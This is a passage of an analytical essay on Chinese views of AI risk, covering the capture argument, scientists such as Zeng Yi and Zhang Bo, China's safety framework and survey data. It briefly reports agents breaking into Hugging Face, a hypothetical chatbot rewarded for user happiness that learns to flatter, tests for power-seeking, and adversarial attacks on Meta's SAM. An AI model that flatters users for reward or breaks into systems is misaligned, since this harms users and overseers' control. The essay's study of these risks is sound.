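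**Joined against American containment.** Here too, I found no text that makes the complete argument. The closest is 虎嗅's *AGI的胆小者游戏* (2026), or "The AGI game of chicken", by the pseudonymous blogger Tang Erseng (唐二僧). Tang guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are short of money. Tang says they have postponed their share offerings, the price of tokens has fallen by more than half from its peak, and only coding brings in enough revenue. Tang infers that the companies want Washington and Beijing to sign something like the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so that the companies can slow down and blame circumstances. Tang advises Chinese developers to weld the accelerator down and to suspect any Western appeal to universal values.

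Unlike Ng, who thinks the leaders want to go on without competitors, Tang thinks they want everyone, themselves included, to stop spending. The evidence for Tang's theory is thin, and according to other reports that month, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares. The title also suits the advice poorly, because in a game of chicken both drivers crash if neither swerves. Tang's published case does not rest on present harms.

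Hu Xijin and the *Global Times* commentary don't join the two arguments either. They accuse Amodei of trying to cage Chinese AI, but agree with him that loss of control is possible. A writer who wanted to add present harms could draw on American critics. *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, from Bender and Hanna's newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticises a radio report on Chinese covert operations for relying only on OpenAI's staff and threat reports, which let the company pose as the good guy. No Chinese text seems to have used the piece.

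Joining the arguments would bring a large audience and little risk from the censor. But it would present China as the victim instead of the people AI harms, such as couriers and the women in faked pictures, who do not benefit when Washington lifts a restriction on a Chinese laboratory. A writer who calls American licensing a trick must also deal with China's own rules, which require companies to register algorithms that can sway opinion. A partial answer is that China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt research that is not, which on paper is close to what LeCun recommends. But the state uses its rules to control speech, while LeCun supports open models because he thinks nobody should control what people read.

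### Whether open-weight interests explain the joining

China has an obvious interest in the capture argument. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which approached the best American models, and said it would release the weights. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that the launch coincided with a speech in Shanghai in which Xi Jinping reaffirmed his support for open-source AI and presented China as a partner to other nations. Reports followed that the Trump administration wanted to ban Chinese open-weight models on national security grounds. BetaKit's *The new AI battle line is drawn* (2026) reports that American companies had sharply increased their use of these cheaper models that year. A strict rule on releasing weights would therefore fall heavily on Chinese laboratories, whatever its purpose.

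If this interest explained why writers join the two arguments, those who join them should discuss open models. So far they hardly do. Zhou's introduction does not mention them, Tang is worried about investment, and Hu complains of a cage for Chinese AI in general. In this sample, the claim that Amodei's target is Chinese open models reached Chinese readers through a British newspaper and a Taiwanese one. Suspicion of containment seems enough to explain what these writers wrote, and it would exist even if every Chinese model were closed.

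Chinese companies also have different interests. Ng's newsletter reported that since late 2025 Alibaba has released the weights of only its weaker models, apparently to earn more from its best ones. An Alibaba executive might welcome a capture argument against Anthropic but dislike one against closed models in general.

The open-weight interest may still matter to editors and officials, because it gives them a reason to welcome the capture argument and to be uneasy about the sexual-image example. To test this, a researcher would have to compare Chinese articles from before and after July 2026 to see whether mentions of present harms and open models rise together. The researcher should also look for articles that both praise Chinese open models and discuss how people use them to harm others.

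Western experts would be of limited use to a writer defending China's position. Ng argues that American limits on chips pushed China to build its own, but he makes the same point about China's threats over rare earths. In his UN speech, LeCun names Chinese companies along with American ones as the danger.

### Lovely's objection

Garrison Lovely, who wrote the *Jacobin* cover story, made the main case against all of this at the end of 2024. If fear of extinction were the product of a Big Tech conspiracy, the heads of the largest companies should be promoting it, so he checked what they had said. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried", Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Of the current leaders of the largest technology firms, only Elon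 Musk said plainly that AI threatens humanity's existence.

Most of the people who did warn of extinction began before they could profit from it. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. He talked about the danger less as the company approached profit, and his September 2024 blog post on the future did not mention extinction. Lovely also points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta fought California's bill on catastrophic risk, which would have been a real chance to burden competitors. An employee of a leading laboratory told him that the founders' concern was usually genuine.

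This refutes the idea that the whole technology industry invented the danger. It is less effective against Ng, who accused only the firms that would rather not compete with open models. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and Meta was giving its models away, so on Ng's theory both should play down the danger, and they did. Lovely reports that in 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to ask him to stop alarming people, and brought LeCun along. Altman's change of tone would make sense if he had used the fear to raise money and no longer needed it, but his 2015 statements are then hard to explain unless he planned very far ahead.

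The bill is harder for the capture argument to explain, because it offered firms protection from competitors and they lobbied against it. A believer in capture can reply that they wanted a federal licence on their own terms, and that Anthropic, now the main target of the charge, is not among the opponents Lovely lists. Later evidence is mixed. In July 2026 Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as united against open models. Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Anthropic had not signed, but Amodei said that he had "never advocated" a ban. OpenAI's signature and Amodei's statement both count against the idea that closed laboratories share a plan to outlaw their open rivals.

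Lovely's evidence is about motives, so it weakens Chinese versions of the argument more the more they depend on claims about motive. Sleepy can still rely on the price list, but Tang's theory is almost entirely about motive. Hu's is much less vulnerable, because he accepts that Amodei's stated fears are sincere and objects to the terms on which Amodei would slow down.

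## Chinese scholars who treat present and extreme risks as one problem

Hu Xijin's example of AI escaping control was a program that might get at people's bank passwords. Several of the Chinese scientists who speak most about AI risk also deliberately connect everyday harms with the danger of human extinction, and they refuse to choose between them. Between them, these scientists give three main reasons: the same technical defects cause both, the same institutions have to deal with both, and preparing for the worst takes so long that it cannot wait until the ordinary problems are solved.

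Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge took a similar position in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), arguing that the two sets of concerns are connected and that researchers working on either have good reason to take the other seriously.

Gong (2023) considers present and extreme risks together in *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, an English opinion piece published in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* in April 2023, soon after the pause letter. Gong reports the complaint that the letter dwells on hypothetical, long-term risks, then lists problems AI was already causing, including biased answers, misinformation and student cheating. Western critics used much the same list against the letter, but Gong uses it to support the letter, concluding that the letter is imperfect but right in spirit. Gong does not show how the two kinds of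 danger are connected, which Zeng Yi tries to do.

### Zeng Yi on present machines and human survival

In his June 2023 essay on the extinction statement, Zeng describes two ways AI might threaten human survival. The long-term danger is a superintelligence that regards people as people regard ants, and competes with them for resources. He thinks the short-term danger is more urgent. It comes from present machines, which understand nothing and so make mistakes that people cannot predict. A program that endangered human survival could not notice, because it does not know what a human being or death is, and people might not notice in time either. AI can also exploit human weaknesses such as hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding, and global networks can then spread the damage.

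Zeng and Emily Bender agree about the machines, but Bender concludes that extinction is a fantasy, while Zeng concludes that people must not trust such machines with anything their survival depends on. His argument therefore does not fit the usual division, in which crude systems harm some people today and brilliant ones might kill everyone later.

The essay's argument is weakest in the step from harm to extinction, because it does not explain how prejudice or false news would kill everybody. Zeng's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the text of his briefing to the UN Security Council that July, suggests a more plausible route. He told the Council that AI should never directly make decisions that destroy human life, that governments should not automate negotiations with one another, and that humans must always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A program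 in the nuclear chain of command could contribute to a catastrophe without having any goals of its own. That danger is serious, but the weapons would do the killing and a nuclear war might still leave survivors, so Zeng is using "extinction" more broadly than usual.

Zeng's case for acting early on superintelligence depends on how long it will take to prepare for it. He told the Council that humans had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. People may first have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. If this work takes thirty years and superintelligence arrives in thirty-five, people who wait ten years for clearer evidence will finish five years too late, even though they were right that the danger was distant. At a talk summarised by IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University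 of Munich, Zeng said the lack of long-term preparation was concerning because societies are not ready for such systems, even if they are decades away.

This argument can hold even if superintelligence is far off, but only if early research is useful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gave researchers a real, small-scale loss of control to study. A critic could still object that nobody can study the safety of a machine nobody knows how to design, but that objection is weaker now than it was in 2023.

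Zeng also cares about present problems for their own sake. In his interview with *Wen Hui Bao*, he complained that AI companies focus on education and health, where the profits are clearer, and contribute very little to biodiversity, climate or fairness. He wanted cities to keep places where nobody needs AI, and people to be free to refuse it. He thought six months was too short to deal with the risks, but better than no preparation.

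### The same defects in small and large systems

Zhang Bo, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and helped to found the field in China, argues most clearly that present and extreme risks share causes. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a post in the newsletter Logogram, collects his statements with those of Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen. Zhang divides AI into three generations. The first followed rules written by experts and was rigid. The second, which includes today's models, learns from data and is powerful, but people cannot explain or properly control it, and small disturbances can make it fail. He hopes that a third generation will combine the strengths of the first two.

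In a 2022 speech, he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant present dangers, especially deepfake fraud, and he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. But he has also warned that humans would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that AI with "subjective consciousness" could have catastrophic consequences. The newsletter's writer thinks that by "subjective consciousness" he means something like the ability to plan strategically and pursue long-term goals.

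RealAI, the security company where Zhang Bo is chief scientist, demonstrated the defect in April 2023. According to *Wen Hui Bao*, its engineers used a small number of specially altered inputs to cause failures in Meta's SAM, a program that separates the objects in a picture. Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI blamed the same opacity and fragility for chatbots' confident false answers. RealAI sells tests and protection for AI systems, so it benefits from worry about these defects, but anyone can repeat an attack on a public model.

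Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, traces both present and extreme risks to the goals that people give machines. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, imagines a chatbot that is rewarded whenever its user's body shows signs of happiness. It learns to flatter the user and repeat the user's own opinions. The chatbot does what its makers trained it to do, but the user is worse off. Safety researchers fear that a far more capable system would follow a badly chosen goal in the same way.

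The argument works best for opacity. If engineers could see why a model refuses someone a loan, the same tools would probably help explain why another model plans a break-in. It works less well for fragility, because a program that mislabels a picture has no goal, and fixing the mistake would not show what goals a superintelligence would have. Zhang Bo's own views also limit the argument. He thinks intelligence and control conflict, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. If he is right, control could become harder as machines improve, even after engineers had fixed today's defects.

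Some evidence also suggests that progress on present and extreme risks can diverge. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tests advanced models and reports on Chinese AI safety, found in the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. A solution that worked for both should have improved both. This is only indirect evidence about the harms Western critics stress, because misuse is not the same as bias or unfair dispatching.

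Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has worked on the problem longest. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevents a machine "superbrain" from surpassing the human one. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but was not sure whether humanity would meet angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues traced the risks of general AI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a "consciousness" that nobody can control. The first two are also problems in models people use now. The newsletter's writer finds the paper muddled, with good reason. It proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then a paragraph later calls doing so extremely difficult.

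Huang later divided risks into sudden ones, like the first atomic bomb, which alarm everyone at once, and gradual ones, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. He counts the flood of poor machine-written text among the gradual risks. Slow damage is hard to notice and measure whatever else people are discussing, which may explain why present harms get too little attention without blaming the people who warn of extinction. Huang signed the pause letter but later said that one should not blunt a spear for being too sharp, and should build a stronger shield. His academy has not been a major producer of such safeguards.

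Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done more to support this work. His laboratory runs some of China's best tests for dangerous capabilities, and his "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should grow equally, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The law is hard to apply because the two have no common unit, and a laboratory can make its line steeper by choosing a generous measure of safety. But it gives a reason not to postpone work on either present or extreme risks, since each gain in capability creates a need for protection at that level.

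The philosopher Zhao Tingyang sees politics as the common cause of present and extreme risks. In the essay that Ding summarised years before ChatGPT, Zhao asks for a self-destruct device, almost unlimited energy so that humans and superintelligence need not compete for it, and a new world politics based on *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), his long-standing idea of a political order that includes everyone. The political condition matters most, because a self-destruct device protects people only if every state installs it, and states in a race have reason not to. It is also the hardest condition to meet, and meeting it may take longer than developing the technology it is supposed to control.

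### One list with unequal weights

Zeng asked the Security Council to consider having one working group for both short-term and long-term challenges, because he thought experts would agree more easily than governments. His June essay proposed a global AI safety committee that would include every country. Neither body exists in that form, but China has built domestic institutions with a similarly broad scope.

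The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment gives both the association's English name, which puts safety before development, and its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which puts development (发展) before safety (安全) and calls the body a research network.

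The most important official text for this question is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released in September 2025. One of them, TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the framework, with present and extreme ones listed together. It expects demand for traditional labour to fall sharply, and warns of emotional dependence on chatbots and the loss of independent learning. It also warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that humans could lose control of advanced systems, for which it proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control".

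Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the framework had brought existential risks into policy. His examples were AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

The framework also says that open-source foundation models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Closed laboratories also use this argument against open models, which suggests that the Chinese state will not simply defend open models against Silicon Valley. But the framework's only remedy is to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others.

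A framework can list present and extreme risks together without giving them equal priority. This one is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer think that controlling politically sensitive content will remain the main purpose of China's binding rules on AI, with discrimination and jobs secondary. They also think China gives more weight to development than to risk. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that humans might lose control of general AI but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China #23* describes official guidelines on AI emergencies that mention extreme risks only briefly.

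Zhou Bowen's official work shows the same imbalance. He chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and at its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the priorities that TC260 published days later include data protection, chatbots that imitate people and the safety of agents. Most of these are present problems, though since the attack on Hugging Face, agents pose both present and extreme risks.

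*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a regular survey by Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models, up from about six a month in the preceding seven months. Chinese tests had expanded beyond toxicity, bias and forbidden content to include power-seeking and help with chemical or biological weapons. One test from Tianjin University looked for self-awareness, and one from Shanghai measured agreement with Chinese values such as harmony. This supports the claim that the same researchers can study both kinds of risk.

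But Concordia AI deliberately limited that survey to the most advanced models and to narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The survey therefore shows that Chinese research on extreme risk was growing, but not how Chinese institutions weigh that risk against present harms such as unfair hiring software or exhausted couriers. Concordia AI also found that industry associations concentrated on content and data security.

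Official attention to loss of control was increasing by July 2026, when Concordia AI published a new edition. In September, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the danger and that TC260 had issued a third version of the framework. Version 2.0 is therefore good evidence of what officials were willing to list in 2025, but it is no longer current.

Companies have been slower than officials. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not join a second round of domestic safety commitments in 2025. None of the Chinese companies that signed the earlier international commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

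### Zeng answers a different charge

These writers say little about the accusation that they repeat a Silicon Valley story. Zeng defends the extinction statement against a different accusation, insisting that attention to risk is not meant to hinder AI development and will keep it steady and healthy. He evidently expected objections from readers who wanted faster progress. Western critics had complained only days before that such warnings neglected the victims of biased software, but he does not seem to have expected that objection from his readers.

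Wong comes closest to acknowledging the critics when he calls the longtermist literature instructive "despite the broader ignominy surrounding the field". He does not explain the ignominy or say whether longtermists deserve it.

The scientists' own writing still provides part of an answer. Someone who wanted to raise an AI company's share price would not say, as Zeng does, that the product understands nothing. He also finds it "very funny, misleading and irresponsible" that chatbots say "I think" when there is no "I" in them.

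Huang's 2015 article and Zhao's essay also came too early to repeat the publicity of 2023. They could still reflect Western influence, since Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence came out in 2014. The Logogram post describes many Chinese researchers, especially younger ones, as well informed about Western arguments, and notes that Huang's three sources of risk match an earlier Western classification. Its writer also suspects that Zhou Bowen took his 45-degree line from a similar graph by the evaluators at METR. This would be borrowing from safety researchers, whom critics like Timnit Gebru accuse of serving the industry, rather than repeating what companies tell investors.

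Some Chinese scholars also helped to write the international argument. Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others (2023). Bernie Sanders, a critic of Silicon Valley, hosted Zeng and Xue when they spoke by video at a panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026.

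The Logogram writer thinks their statements are unlikely to be a performance for foreigners, because most were speeches in Chinese to audiences in China, with no publicity abroad. But the writer suspects that some experts, especially those who started recently and say little of substance, talk about safety to join a worldwide class of farsighted people. That motive would apply less to Huang, who began in 2015, before the subject became fashionable.

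The official line also differs. A Chinese expert says in China Daily that Framework 2.0 brings China closer to international norms. Officials who want credit for joining a consensus have little reason to call part of it an American invention.

### What surveys ask

It is unknown how common the sceptical view is in China, because the available surveys ask about AI in general and not about extinction. Most of the scientists in this section were chosen for the Logogram post because they talk about safety, so they aren't a representative sample of their profession. The think tank that gave loss of control a modest priority may be closer to ordinary expert opinion. Its reason was that loss of control is unlikely soon, which is one part of the Western argument, but the newsletter's summary includes no claim that the warnings harm anyone.

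*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), Fudan University's June 2026 report on superintelligence, lists Duan Weiwen among the scholars on its opening pages. The listing shows only that Duan has some connection with a report that treats superintelligence as worth studying. Duan's view of the distraction argument is unknown.

An essay in Asterisk on Chinese enthusiasm for AI quotes the most widely used survey figures without giving sample sizes. The table lists them alongside the 566 responses to the questionnaire that Zeng's centre ran after the pause letter. That questionnaire has no American comparison.

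| Survey | What people agreed with or reported | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | AI does more good than harm | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| University of Queensland and KPMG, 2025 | Willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work | 73% | 52% |
| The same | Use AI intentionally | 88% | 48% |
| Zeng's centre, April 2023 | Continued development of large models is good for society | 86% | |
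| The same | Every large model in public-facing use needs a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework | 91% | |

None of these answers is a judgement about extinction. A person can think that AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks and still think there is a 5% chance of disaster. In Zeng's survey, at least 77% of respondents approved of further development and also wanted compulsory rules, assuming everyone answered both questions. TIME (2023) reported the 91% figure as a finding about "the Chinese public", which an online questionnaire of this kind cannot represent.

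The Asterisk essay gives another reason for caution, that a high score may partly reflect fear. In one set of answers it cites, 95% were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. The essay traces this to the 1990s, when state-sector layoffs left more than 24 million workers without their jobs by the end of 1999. It argues that people learned to see economic change as a force nobody could stop, and to move with it before it left them behind. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the agent OpenClaw.

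### Why extinction talk might be rarer in China

Extinction from AI seems to be a less common subject in China than in the United States, though nobody has measured the difference and it may have narrowed in 2026. As early as January 2024, Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos of red lines that AI must not cross if humanity is to avoid existential risks. If the difference is real, Western sceptics probably did not cause it, since so few Chinese writers cite them.

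The priority China gives to development explains more. Mao adapted Stalin's saying that those who fall behind get beaten, and Chinese schools teach the lesson through the story of how the Qing empire missed the industrial revolution. Someone taught this may see slowing down as more dangerous than AI itself. The priority on development would also explain why Zeng defended the extinction statement as good for development.

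Fatalism probably matters too. Many respondents to Zeng's questionnaire thought a pause would achieve nothing. Warnings are of little use to people who think the change is coming anyway, and a worker who expects to lose a job next year has a more immediate worry. The Asterisk essay contrasts American calls to stop or steer AI with the experience of Chinese workers in the 1990s, who had no such option. But that history concerns unemployment, and the essay does not show that people have the same attitude toward extinction.

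A third possibility is that Chinese people worry less because they expect the government to stop a dangerous system, a reasonable expectation given the government's power over companies. But the surveys above measure trust in AI, not trust in the state, and the Asterisk essay gives evidence against this explanation. Many workers who had relied on the party felt deceived in the 1990s, and people rushed to install OpenClaw in 2026 despite repeated official warnings about its security.

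Censorship certainly affects the wider debate. Human Rights in China (2026) reports research that found political requirements are increasingly part of China's technical standards for generative AI. But censors have not kept extinction out of print. The *Global Times* published both of Zeng's 2023 texts, and the Logogram writer thinks experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its view. Censorship more easily explains the silence about the layoffs of the 1990s, because officials have censored or left out most records of them. Its effect on extinction talk is more likely indirect. State media promote a hopeful picture of technology, so an editor who wants to please them has less reason to commission an essay on human extinction, even though nobody has forbidden it.
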